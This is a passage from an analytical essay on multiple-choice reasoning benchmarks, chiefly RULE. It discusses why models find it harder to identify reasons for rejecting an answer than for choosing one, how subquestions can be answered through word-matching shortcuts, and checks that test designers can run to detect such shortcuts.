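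The human results in this table are hard to compare with the model's because the workers differed in how careful they were, while a single model has no such variation. A careful worker will get more of both kinds of question right than a careless one, which produces a link between the two even if no one's answers depend on their reasons.

The human figures also seem to come from the same answers used to decide which subquestions stayed in the dataset. Removing the subquestions that these workers got wrong would have raised their subquestion scores. This would explain why they scored higher on the subquestions (89.1%) than on the main questions (79.1%), the reverse of the final results. Kawabata and Sugawara avoided this problem in the final human scores by using different workers.

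### A test where the two did go together

Some later models do show a link between understanding mistakes and answering correctly. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,997 questions about images, each with a line of reasoning that contained one mistake. GPT-5 inserted the mistakes and experts checked them. The models had to decide whether each mistake was a misreading of the image, a use of the wrong knowledge, a misunderstanding of the question or a logical error.

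The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, identified the type of mistake in 66.65% of cases. The lower of two scores for human experts was 76.22%. Shi and colleagues then asked a model to answer 400 of the original questions, 200 for which it had identified the mistake and 200 for which it had not.

| | Mistake identified | Mistake not identified | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | 71.5% | 15.5 |
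| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 85.0% | 72.0% | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 85.5% | 74.5% | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B Instruct | 80.5% | 71.0% | 9.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.0% | 72.5% | 2.5 |

Four of the five models did clearly better on questions whose mistakes they had identified. The exception, Llama 4 Maverick, was also the weakest at identifying mistakes, getting 39.46% right. With four types to choose from, about half of its right choices could have been lucky guesses, which would hide any link with its answers. Guessing may have had a similar but smaller effect on the eliminative results of the 2023 models.

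Easy questions could explain some or all of the link, since a model is more likely both to answer them correctly and to spot what is wrong with a bad solution. Another experiment better tests whether the diagnosis itself is useful. On 200 questions, GPT-5.2 answered 80.0% correctly without help and 80.5% when it also saw the flawed reasoning. Telling it which step was wrong raised this to 82.0%, and telling it the type of mistake raised it to 89.5%. With the same help, Llama 4 Maverick improved only from 73.0% to 76.5%. So a stronger model can use an accurate account of a mistake to find the right answer, though this does not show that it looks for such mistakes when it answers by itself.

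Unlike RULE, *MMErroR* uses questions about images, puts the mistakes in a line of reasoning instead of an answer option, and has the model choose a category instead of a specific reason. The results don't show how GPT-5.2 would do on RULE, but they are a reason not to assume that the pattern from 2023 still holds.

### Newer models on logical reading

Models have become much better at questions like RULE's main questions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 93.76% on ReClor in the updated results of *GLoRE* (2023), a collection of logical reasoning tests. That is higher than the 91.5% that people got on RULE's main questions by majority vote, though the two scores cover different questions because RULE uses ReClor's training set.

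The LSAT results are higher still. GPT-5 scored 99.1% in logical reasoning on ten older tests. Ku also used a test from April 2025, which the models could not have memorized because it came out after the developers had finished collecting their training data. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered all 77 questions on that test correctly, including 50 on logical reasoning. Stronger models have come out since.

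However, scores depend on the source of the questions. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions from several English and Chinese exams. On arguments with four answer options, the models scored between 81.2% and 89.9%, and people scored 85.2%. DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest, although it scored 97.8% on the logical reasoning questions from the older LSATs. Liu and colleagues also made a harder set from questions that a smaller model had got wrong, and the models averaged 37.97% on it. Choosing questions that a model got wrong is bound to produce low scores, and could also select questions with faulty answer keys.

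Unlike InstructGPT in 2023, the newer models benefit from reasoning before they answer. Turning off this reasoning lowered GPT-5's logical reasoning score on the older LSATs from 99.1% to 95.3%, and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 94.0%. Telling the models to state why they rejected each wrong option made no meaningful difference. They may already do this without being told, and the best models had little room to improve.

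Ku's grades for the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B are the closest recent evidence on reasons for individual options, though the model is small. It averaged 8.9 points out of 10 when its final answer was right and 4.7 when it was wrong, but much of this difference comes from the scoring. If a model's final answer matches its reasoning, a wrong answer means that it misjudged both the option it chose and the correct one. It gets no points for either, so it can score at most six. The two averages are 89% and 78% of their respective maximums, a much smaller difference.

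The grades still helped to choose between answers. Ku trained the same small model to predict them and used it to pick the best of five attempts at each question. On the 50 logical reasoning questions from April 2025, this method got 62% right, compared with 50% for a majority vote among the five attempts. The difference is only six questions, so it needs confirmation on a larger test.

None of these studies tests a current leading model on choosing the reasons for accepting or rejecting each option, as RULE does. Running RULE on such a model would be simple, but the results would be harder to analyze than in 2023. A model that got 98% of the main questions right would get only about 19 wrong. Those 19 would have about 60 subquestions in total, too few for a useful comparison of how well the model chooses reasons after right and wrong answers.

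Mistakes in the dataset would also matter more. If its answers were unrelated to each other, the same model would need to get about 97% of the subquestions right to reach 90% consistency. Since perhaps 10% of RULE's rationales are unsatisfactory, even a model that understood the passages perfectly might fall short.

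## Why reasons for rejecting an option are harder than reasons for choosing one

InstructGPT was much better at finding the reason for choosing a correct option than the reason for rejecting a distractor (88.4% against 57.1%), and people showed a similar but smaller gap. One possible cause is that eliminative subquestions contain negatives and are often clumsily worded. InstructGPT may also not have understood what was wrong with the distractors, or its training may have given it much more practice at finding right answers than at faulting wrong ones. Selective subquestions may also be unusually easy, which would produce a gap even if eliminative ones were of ordinary difficulty.

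### Leaving out the subquestion

Kawabata and Sugawara used a task they call rationale alignment to try to separate the effect of wording from understanding. They gave InstructGPT the passage, the main question, one of its options and the four rationales, but no subquestion, and asked it to choose the rationale that validates the option's correctness. The prompt began with five solved examples, two about correct options and three about incorrect ones. The table compares the results, in percent, with those on the ordinary subquestions.

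| What InstructGPT received | Correct options | Incorrect options |
|---|---|---|
| Subquestion, after examples from ReClor | 88.4 | 57.1 |
| Subquestion, after examples from RULE | 90.0 | 63.0 |
| Option without a subquestion, with an instruction | 89.7 | 31.5 |
| Option without a subquestion or an instruction | 88.7 | 28.1 |

Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that InstructGPT was seriously deficient in understanding reasons for rejection. They suggest that such models may find the correct answer without properly telling it apart from the distractors.

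The results do not fit this conclusion very well. Both tasks use the same rationales, so a poor grasp of them should lower both scores, and it does not explain why accuracy on incorrect options was 26 to 32 points lower without the subquestion. The negative wording cannot be the main problem either, because removing it should then have helped. The subquestions, though clumsy, apparently helped InstructGPT, probably because they make it clear that the option is wrong and that the task is to find the reason.

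The alignment task is less clear. No rationale can show that a wrong option is correct, so a model that takes the request literally has no good answer. It might pick the selective rationale, the only one that supports any option.

There is some evidence against this explanation. Three of the five examples paired an incorrect option with the reason for rejecting it, so InstructGPT could have inferred the task from them. When Kawabata and Sugawara removed the instruction and kept the examples, accuracy fell slightly, so the wording of the instruction cannot be the whole problem. InstructGPT's answers also depended partly on which option it was given. If it had chosen the selective rationale 89.7% of the time regardless of the option, it would have been right for only about 3% of the incorrect options.

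InstructGPT probably misunderstood the task if most of the rationales it chose by mistake were selective, and probably confused the reasons if most were reasons against other distractors. The published accuracies do not separate these two kinds of mistake. A better experiment would tell the model that the option is wrong and ask which rationale explains why. It would also test people, since Kawabata and Sugawara give no human score for the task.

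### Negated questions

Negation was a plausible cause of the difficulty. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues, who tested InstructGPT and two older families of models on six sets of questions about negation. The models often ignored negation and failed to reason correctly with it.

Kawabata and Sugawara cite a different test, CondaQA. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) describes it as pairing each question with a passage containing a negative and three edited versions of that passage: a paraphrase, one that changes what the negative applies to, and one that removes the negative. CondaQA therefore tests whether a model understands negatives in a passage, whereas RULE's eliminative subquestions have the negative in the question.

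Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, added a negative to questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?", so that any city except Madrid would be a suitable answer. They then counted how often a model repeated its original answer, using only questions it had first answered correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. The six open models ranged from 37% to 71%.

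Open models were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of them to find out why. Negation weakens the model's retrieval of the original answer, Madrid, and strengthens another answer of the same type, such as Paris. If the model is very confident in Madrid, the weakening may not be enough to stop it from repeating that answer.

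"What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a person might assume that the "not" was a mistake. Overlooking a negative would also matter less in RULE. If a model missed the "not" in the subquestion about confusing probability and certainty, the rationale on that subject would still look like the best match, because the other rationales are about other options.

Some models handle negation perfectly when the rules are explicit. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of logical rules and told them how to interpret "not". Under some interpretations, a statement can be undefined instead of true or false. Two leading models got everything right on the main set of problems. The best open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the interpretation. So difficulty with negation depends heavily on the model and on how clearly the question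 specifies the task.

### Adding the rationales to the main question

In another experiment, Kawabata and Sugawara asked InstructGPT the main questions and gave it the rationales as extra information. It answered 72.2% correctly without rationales, 91.4% with the selective rationale, 66.0% with eliminative rationales, and 89.6% with both kinds.

The fall to 66.0% is surprising, because a valid reason to reject a distractor should make the question easier. A reader with a good reason to reject each of the three distractors could answer without understanding the correct option. Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that InstructGPT could not use eliminative rationales and that these rationales confused the model. They also see some confusion in the result with both kinds of rationale, but that result is only 1.8 points below the one with the selective rationale alone, and the difference could be chance.

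Selective rationales may have been easier because they gave the answer away. Kawabata and Sugawara checked 50 selective and 50 eliminative rationales for any that merely repeat their option, and found three selective ones. In one, the option is that Kimmy is a highly paid and very popular actress, and the rationale is that everything in the passage indicates that she is rich and famous.

Three in 50 is too few to explain a gain of 19 points. But a rationale can point to an option without repeating it, and RULE's rationales had to do that to pass the matching task. InstructGPT could match a rationale to its option in the same way and choose that option without understanding the reason.

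This habit would also explain why eliminative rationales did harm. They point to distractors just as clearly, and the label "Rationale:" in the prompt does not show whether a reason is for or against an option. The 50 eliminative rationales included one that Kawabata and Sugawara counted as a repetition of its option. The option is that the speed at which people direct their eyes is related to intelligence and not to overall health. The rationale is that this speed has been closely associated with overall health. It contradicts the option but shares many of its words, so a model that matched words would choose the option it was supposed to reject.

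The experiment therefore shows that InstructGPT did not use the rationales as a careful reader would, and its gain from the selective rationales is poor evidence that it understood them. A fairer test would label each rationale as a reason for or against an option, without naming the option.

### Why selective subquestions are easier

A full group of four rationales has one reason for choosing an option and three for rejecting one. Suppose a model can tell these two kinds apart but understands nothing else. It will get every selective subquestion right, because only one rationale is a reason for choosing. On eliminative subquestions it has to guess among the three reasons for rejecting, and will be right 33% of the time.

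Kawabata and Sugawara told writers not to state that an option was right or wrong, but readers can often still tell which it was from the rationale. In the example of Trisha and Jerod, only the selective rationale describes a disagreement, and the selective subquestion asks where the disagreement comes from.

The selective subquestion is also close to the main question. To choose "adequate as it is", a reader has to notice that Trisha and Jerod disagree about it, and the selective rationale adds little to that observation. The reason for rejecting "no longer traditional" is a separate fact about the passage, and a reader who has already found a good answer may never have looked for it.

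InstructGPT's high selective score is therefore weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, and its eliminative score should be compared with a higher baseline. If the model could always recognize the selective rationale and guessed among the others when it could not identify the right one, a score of 57.1% would mean that it identified the right one without guessing for about 36% of the distractors. People have the same advantages on selective subquestions, which may explain some of their 14-point drop. A test designer could make the two types closer in difficulty by adding plausible but mistaken reasons for choosing the correct option.

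### Picking the wrong answer out of two

An eliminative subquestion in RULE both sets a negative task and requires the reason for rejecting an option. In *It's Not Easy Being Wrong*, Balepur, Palta and Rudinger (2023) tested the negative task largely on its own. They took 500 questions from each of four sets on common sense and school science, and removed wrong answers until each question had two options. They avoided mathematics, where the only clear reason to reject an answer may be that another is right. They then asked models to pick the correct option or, in a separate prompt, the incorrect one. With only two options, identifying either one also identifies the other.

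Each prompt had ten solved examples. In half of the tests, the models also wrote out their reasoning, and the examples showed them how to argue for or against one option without discussing the other. This kept them from simply finding the correct answer and naming the one that was left. These are the results for GPT-3.5, in percent:

| | Correct option | Incorrect option | Correct option, with reasoning | Incorrect option, with reasoning |
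|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 89.0 | 77.8 | 93.7 | 85.3 |
| Social IQa | 83.8 | 82.0 | 86.5 | 74.8 |
| ARC | 91.4 | 85.6 | 94.8 | 85.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 89.2 | 74.5 | 91.1 | 85.3 |

GPT-3.5 scored about eight points lower on average when asked to pick the incorrect option instead of the correct one, and about nine points lower when it also wrote out its reasoning. All seven models did worse at picking the incorrect option on all four question sets. Random variation between attempts does not fully explain the difference. On CommonsenseQA, without written reasoning, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 97.3% of the time when asked for the correct option twice, but its choices of correct and incorrect options were consistent with each other only 81.3% of the time.

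Smaller models often did the opposite of what the prompt asked. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 2 13B picked the correct option 85.8% of the time when asked to, but picked the incorrect option only 26.6% of the time when asked to do that instead. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model must have usually picked the correct option, even after ten examples of picking the incorrect one.

Balepur and colleagues read 50 faulty explanations from the three largest models. Most contained reasoning mistakes or failed to argue that the chosen option was wrong, and some defended it as correct. Many of the explanations that didn't argue against the option came from questions that were already negative. If a question asks what someone would *not* do, for example, the incorrect option is something the person would do. RULE may have a similar problem when a main question asks what an argument fails to show.

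The negative task alone therefore made models less accurate, even on fairly easy questions. But GPT-3.5's average drop is much smaller than the 31-point gap between InstructGPT's selective and eliminative scores on RULE. The two comparisons use different models, questions and numbers of options, so subtracting one figure from the other would not show how much of RULE's gap comes from the negative task.

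### Eliminating options without asking for reasons

Models can also eliminate options without being asked which ones are wrong. In *PoE*, Ma and Du (2023) had a small model score every option as a possible answer, replaced those that scored below average with a placeholder, and had the model choose from the rest. On argument questions like those in graduate admission tests, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 68.8%. The method did well on other logical tasks but reduced accuracy on four tasks about common sense or social situations. In a variant that removed only the lowest-scoring option, the correct option remained 91.9% of the time.

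*Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) eliminates options using the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and so on. The method corrects for the model's tendency to favor certain letters, deletes the options with below-average scores, and prompts the model again with the rest. Across six models, average accuracy rose from 69.6% to 75.9% on arithmetic questions with seven options, and from 46.3% to 48.9% on difficult academic questions with ten.

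Zhu and colleagues then changed the end of the prompt from "Answer:" to "Incorrect Option:" and used the new probabilities to eliminate options. On the arithmetic questions, Qwen2.5 14B scored 79.0% when it answered directly but 64.7% when it eliminated options this way. Removing one option at a time lowered the score to 40.7%. Small errors add up because the model has to keep the correct option through six rounds. Keeping it 86% of the time in each round would produce a score of about 40%.

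Some of these distractors were easy to reject. In one sample prompt, the options for 7741 times 3149 include "house" and "Banana". A model that can usually find the right product presumably has the knowledge to reject both words, so a weak grasp of the distractors is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

Balepur and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from training text, which probably contains far more explanations of why an answer is correct than of why another is wrong. Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation. It is plausible, particularly for Qwen2.5 14B, which had no solved examples showing what should follow "Incorrect Option:". But neither group tested it by changing the training data.

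RULE's results provide a little evidence that practice helps. When the prompt contained solved subquestions instead of ReClor questions, eliminative accuracy rose by about six points for InstructGPT and five for Llama 2 70B, but fell by six for Vicuna 13B, a smaller model. Yoon and colleagues also reduced failures on negated questions with additional training that pushes the model further from its original answer the more confident it was. These results show that training can reduce the problem, but not that a lack of suitable training caused it.

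### Reasoning models

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests 31 newer models on both choosing and eliminating answers to multiple-choice questions, which allows a comparison of the two. In the ordinary version, a model chooses one answer. In the elimination version, it is asked to list all the wrong options. Its score for each question is the share of wrong options it listed, or zero if it also listed the correct answer.

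A model could get the same score on both versions by eliminating everything except the answer it would have chosen. A lower score on elimination therefore means that the model failed to use its ability to pick the correct answer. The table gives percentage scores on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test of college subjects. The "Thinking" versions of Qwen3 reason before they answer, unlike the "Instruct" versions.

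| | Choosing | Eliminating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 86.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 90.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 84.4 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 85.8 | 83.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5 | 93.8 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5 | 93.4 |

The Instruct versions lost 10 to 13 points when they had to eliminate options, while the Thinking versions lost two or three. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Reasoning probably helps because a model can first work out the answer and then list the other options, a method that Balepur and colleagues ruled out in their examples.

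Some of the losses come from caution rather than mistakes, since a model loses points for every distractor it leaves in. Llama 3.1 70B, which eliminated options least often, fell from 75.4% to 14.2%. The advantage of reasoning was also less clear on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the Thinking versions lost four or five points, the larger Instruct version lost seven, and the smaller one lost two.

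Smaller models without this kind of reasoning still have trouble. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that all the models it tested on questions about images became less accurate when they had to reject three options instead of choosing one. Qwen2.5-VL 7B's accuracy fell from 64.9% to 52.8% on one set of questions about bird photographs.

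A model can list the wrong options without knowing why they are wrong, so these results do not show that reasoning models would do equally well on RULE's two types of subquestion. Ku's grades for the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B are more direct evidence. When the model's final answer was correct, it gave at least 3.9 of the five official reasons on average, so it must have given at least 2.9 of the four reasons for rejecting distractors, or about 73%. It had to write these reasons itself, whereas InstructGPT chose from a list and got 57.1% of the eliminative subquestions right.

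## Checking that the subquestions cannot be answered by shortcuts

Subquestions are also multiple-choice, so a model can answer one correctly without understanding the reason being tested. Designers can check for shortcuts by hiding part of the question and measuring how far the score falls. In RULE, the most important part to hide is the passage, since the reason for accepting or rejecting an option should depend on what the passage says.

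### Removing the passage

Researchers call this check context ablation. Kawabata and Sugawara ran it on InstructGPT twice, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with five. The table shows InstructGPT's percent accuracy without the passage and the change, in percentage points, from its accuracy with the passage.

| | No examples | Change | Five examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
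| Main questions | 41.0 | −23.0 | 42.5 | −29.7 |
| All subquestions | 58.8 | −4.2 | 70.5 | 0.0 |
| Selective | 86.4 | −3.7 | 86.9 | −3.1 |
| Eliminative | 53.4 | −4.3 | 64.7 | +1.7 |

(The 53.4% is probably a misprint, because the other two subquestion scores in that column imply about 49%.)

Without the passage, InstructGPT lost 23 to 30 percentage points on the main questions but at most about four on the subquestions. Guessing gives 25% on both. The model kept about 40% of its lead over guessing on the main questions, compared with 89% on the subquestions with no examples and all of it with five.

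Kawabata and Sugawara conclude that the wording of the subquestions depends to some extent on their answer options, and suggest that this may make the subquestions difficult for models. A simpler interpretation is that it makes many of them easy, because a model can answer without the passage if a subquestion's wording points to one of the rationales.

The five examples may have encouraged this. InstructGPT scored about 70% with the passage when its prompt contained solved subquestions from RULE, which probably showed it what a matching pair looks like.

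A subquestion score of 70% is poor evidence of reading if the same model gets 70% without the passage. Equal scores do not prove that InstructGPT ignored the passage when it had one, because it could have reached some answers by reading and others by matching, and the total would not show which. But most of the subquestions apparently did not require the passage, although the main questions usually did. This would help explain why InstructGPT did no better on the subquestions after answering the main question correctly.

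### How a model can match a rationale to its option

An invented example shows how the matching works. A library director argues that opening on Sundays would bring in more visitors, because many residents work the rest of the week. The main question is which fact would weaken this argument, and one distractor is that librarians would receive higher pay on Sundays. The eliminative subquestion asks why the librarians' higher pay on Sundays does not weaken the argument. Its options are:

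- People who came on Sunday instead of Saturday would not add to the number of visitors.
- The parking lot is just as small on the other days of the week.
- Higher pay for librarians affects the library's costs, not its number of visitors.
- If the bookstore nearby is closed, more people might come to the library.

Someone who has never seen the passage can pick the third option, because only that option mentions librarians or pay. The rationale still gives a real reason and fits only one distractor, as RULE's instructions require. The shortcut appears because the subquestion has to name the distractor, and a rationale that fits only one distractor will usually mention that distractor's subject.

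The real subquestion about Trisha and Jerod has the same weakness. The phrase "no longer traditional" appears in the eliminative subquestion and its correct answer, but not in the other two rationales.

The same kind of overlap occurs in Visual Commonsense Reasoning, the test about movie scenes. *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2022) gives an example in which the correct rationale repeats the labels of two people and the word "speaking" from the correct answer. In some of its experiments, models had to choose the rationale after being given the answer but not the question. An analysis of the weight models placed on each word suggested that they relied mainly on the answer and less on the question.

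Kawabata and Sugawara found few rationales that merely restate their option, but this is weak evidence of how many subquestions a model can answer by matching words. For example, the rationale about librarians' pay does not restate its option, yet a model can still answer its subquestion this way.

RULE's human check would not have removed subquestions that can be answered by matching words either, because an obvious match makes a subquestion easier to get right. The instructions told workers to spend no more than five minutes on five questions, which gave them a reason to match words too. Nobody has tested how well people do on RULE without the passage, so it is unclear how much the human scores depend on reading it.

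Matching words may be only part of the explanation, because a model could also reconstruct the passage from the options and then reason about it properly. Writers had to make each rationale understandable without the main question, so the rationales often summarize the passage. A reader who sees only the options of the Trisha and Jerod subquestions learns most of the argument: Trisha thinks families used to be better, Jerod thinks they are good now, and both think families are no longer traditional.

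A designer could tell the two explanations apart by rewriting the rationales so that they share no distinctive words with their subquestions. If accuracy without the passage then falls sharply, the model was probably matching words. If accuracy stays high, the rationales reveal the passage's content.

### Students who chose the reason that fitted

People can also choose a reason because it fits an answer they have already given. Chu and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Griffard and Wandersee, who gave four two-tier items on photosynthesis to six pre-medical students, five of them high achievers. The students treated the list of reasons as a separate multiple-choice question and picked the reason that followed logically from their first answer. None of them found their own reason in the list and selected it. Griffard and Wandersee suggested that the items measured test-taking skill more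 than knowledge of photosynthesis.

Chu and colleagues object that the items were written for secondary school students, and that university students would probably know more. This could explain why the students did not find their own reasons in the list, since their reasons may have been more detailed. The strategy is still a problem, because a younger student with no reason at all could use it too. Six students are enough to show that people use the strategy, but too few to show how common it is.

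Picking the best-fitting reason is easier in RULE than in a two-tier test. A student who gets the first part of a two-tier item wrong will tend to choose a reason that fits the wrong answer, and so gets no credit for the pair. A RULE subquestion states which option it is about and whether that option is correct, so a model using this strategy always starts with the right judgment of the option.

### Answering from the list of rationales alone

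RULE protects well against a model that ignores the subquestion, because the subquestions about a passage share one list of rationales. A model that gave the same rationale for every subquestion in a group could get at most about 31% right.

Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a test on the same principle. They searched six sets of common-sense questions for pairs in which the correct answer to each question was a plausible wrong answer to the other. For example, both questions in a pair might have the options "the sun" and "the rain", with a different one correct for each question. A model that uses only the options cannot do better than chance on such pairs.

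The resulting test had 820 questions. Balepur and Rudinger ranked 12 models on it and on the original questions. The two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of about 0.9, even though many of the models did better than chance on the original questions when they saw only the options. So a model that can answer without the question does not necessarily ignore the question when it has one.

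A shared list does not stop a model from ignoring the passage, because the model can still match the subquestion to a rationale. A designer therefore has to check for each kind of shortcut separately. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical questions about images, tests for cues in the options' form, in the text of the question and options, and in the images. The text was a bigger problem than the options' form. A model given the question and options but no image got 53.75% right.

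Tests that do not share their options have more to worry about, particularly with models that reason before answering. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the answer options. They define exploitation as the accuracy a model gains from seeing the options, beyond what guessing would add:

E = (A(options) − 1/k) − A(free) × (k − 1)/k

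Here k is the number of options, A(options) is the model's accuracy when it sees them, and A(free) is its accuracy when it has to produce the answer itself. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right without options. If it guesses among four options on the other 40%, it should get another 10% of the questions right, for a total of 70%. If it actually scores 90%, its exploitation is 20 points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options, and the difference was even larger for reasoning models. Models sometimes worked out an answer, did not find it in the list and chose the nearest option, but this can explain only part of the difference. It happened in about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them.

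"Exploitation" is too harsh a word for some of this gap, because options can also show a model what form the answer should take or help it correct an arithmetic error. The automatic grader for free answers was also strict, so it may have rejected some answers because of how the model wrote them. Even so, a gap this large means a multiple-choice score can greatly overstate what a model could do without the options.

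Raman and colleagues also tested models with the question hidden and only the options shown. Every reasoning model did better than every non-reasoning model, and Qwen3 32B did best, at 13 points above guessing. Most models gained less from the options on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and harder distractors, than on the original MMLU, which has four. But reasoning models still did better on MMLU-Pro, relative to guessing, than non-reasoning models did on MMLU.

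In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues also measured how much reasoning helps models answer from the options alone. Across 36 combinations of a model and a test, reasoning improved accuracy on complete questions in at least 25, but on options alone in only 15. Letting models reason for longer barely helped when the question was missing. The two studies agree that options contain usable information, but they give different impressions of how much reasoning helps models use it.

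Balepur and colleagues also show how to repair a question, using one that asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which is one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine without seeing the question because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle, which is wrong. A single example does not show how often such repairs work, but rationales should likewise be written so that none stands out from the rest in subject, length or style.

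### "None of the above"

A designer might add "None of the above" so that a model cannot just choose the best match. But in RULE, InstructGPT did badly when this was the correct answer, especially if the prompt had no solved example with that answer. Kawabata and Sugawara report percentages for five batches of subquestions, and readers can work out the counts from these.

| Batch | Example with "None" as the answer | Correct | Accuracy |
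|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 3 of 29 | 10.3% |
| 2 | no | 7 of 27 | 25.9% |
| 3 | no | 0 of 17 | 0.0% |
| 4 | yes | 7 of 16 | 43.8% |
| 5 | yes | 54 of 133 | 40.6% |

The example appears to help a lot, but some of the apparent benefit may come from differences between the subquestions. Of the 149 subquestions with an example, 133 come from a single batch, and the batches contained different subquestions. A fairer comparison would use the same subquestions with and without the example.

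When "None of the above" was an incorrect option, InstructGPT got about 70% right, the same as its overall accuracy, so the distractor hardly affected its accuracy. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found the same pattern in 28 later models on MMLU questions. When they replaced a distractor with "None of the above", scores stayed close to normal. When they replaced the correct answer with it, scores typically fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest models in the study, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%.

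People have trouble with this option too. Tam and colleagues cite a study in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42% when this option was the correct answer. Models did relatively well in mathematics, where they could calculate the answer and see that it was missing. It is harder to tell that the correct reason is missing, because a test-taker has to decide whether the best reason listed is good enough.

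Training can change how readily a model chooses "None of the above". Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions that included this option, using both right and wrong responses. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when the option was correct, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a distractor. The model may have learned mainly to choose it more often. Unlike InstructGPT, some reasoning models choose the option too often. When Raman and colleagues hid the question and included a "none" option, reasoning models chose it 55.82% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning often treated the task as a trick question.

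A low score on these subquestions may therefore reflect a model's habits more than its understanding. A designer who uses the option should report separate scores for subquestions where it is correct and those where it is not. Replacing a failed rationale with a newly written one would usually be better.

### Subquestions that give away other answers

RULE's subquestions reveal the answer to their main question. A selective subquestion names the correct option. Each eliminative subquestion rules out one distractor, so three eliminative subquestions together leave only the correct option.

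If a model sees all the subquestions about a passage at once, it can assign each rationale to one subquestion and get the last one by elimination. Each question should therefore go to the model in a separate conversation. This includes the main question, because the model's answer to it could influence its choice of rationales. Solved examples in the prompt should also come from other passages.

A subquestion can reveal whether the option it names is correct, even when it is asked in a separate conversation. A designer could avoid this by asking which statement best explains whether the option is correct, and offering reasons both for and against it. The model would then have to decide whether the option is correct as well as why.

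### A procedure for designers

Before using a new set of subquestions, a designer should run the following checks on several strong models. For the check without the passage, the designer should also test people.

| What the test-taker receives | What a score well above chance suggests |
|---|---|
| Rationales only | The correct one stands out by its form or content |
| Subquestion and rationales, no passage | The wording matches, or the rationales give away the passage |
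| Main question and options, no passage | The main question has shortcuts of its own |

Researchers should also score a simple program that chooses the rationale sharing the most words with the subquestion. This takes almost no compute, and a high score would show that a program can pass the test without any understanding.

To find individual faulty items, the designer can give a model each item four times without the passage, with the correct rationale in a different position each time. A model is very unlikely to get all four right by guessing. When a model succeeds, the designer should also ask it to describe the argument the passage probably contained. The *BenchMarker* toolkit by Balepur and colleagues does something similar by hiding the question, and reports a shortcut only if models find the answer but fail to infer the question. GPT-5 and human judges agreed on 82% of these decisions,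 so a person should review the items before anyone changes them.

Rewriting a faulty item is usually better than deleting it. If a designer deletes every item that one model can answer without the passage, the remaining items may be unusually hard for that model but still easy for others, as happened with the examination questions that Ovcharov screened.

The best repair for word matching is to give every rationale the same subject. The options for the subquestion about librarians' pay could be:

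- The argument is about how many people would visit, not what it would cost.
- The argument has already counted the extra pay as a cost.
- The argument assumes that volunteers would run the library on Sundays.
- The argument compares Sundays with Saturdays, when librarians get the same higher pay.

Each of these would be a good reason for some passage, and you need the actual passage to tell which one is right. But each subquestion now needs its own list, so the test loses the protection of a shared list. The designer can restore that protection by writing a second version of the passage in which, say, volunteers run the library on Sundays and the third reason is correct. A model that ignores the passage will give the same answer both times and get at most one right.

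Repairing items can introduce new faults. Balepur and colleagues found that MMLU-Pro, which used model-written distractors to make MMLU harder, has some implausible distractors and some questions with more than one correct answer. Revised items should therefore go through all the checks again, including the one with people.

A model that can answer with a single letter could also be asked to write its reason before seeing the rationales, then pick the closest one. Raman and colleagues used a similar method, in which models worked out an answer before seeing the options, then chose one immediately. The test works less well for reasoning models, which can reason again once they see the rationales.

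The designer should publish the scores from every check next to the ordinary scores, using the same models and solved examples for both. Readers also need the exact prompts, the order of the options, separate results for "None of the above", and a record of which items were changed or removed. If the designer also publishes the result for each item, readers can recalculate a model's score on only the subquestions it could not answer without the passage.

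## What a gap shows about understanding, and what it does not

Suppose a designer has removed the shortcuts from a set of subquestions, and a model still answers main questions correctly while failing many of their subquestions. One could argue that the model did not reach its answers by reasoning:

1. Anyone who answers a main question by working through the reasons can identify those reasons when asked.
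2. The model answered the main question correctly but could not identify the reasons.
3. The model therefore did not answer by working through the reasons.

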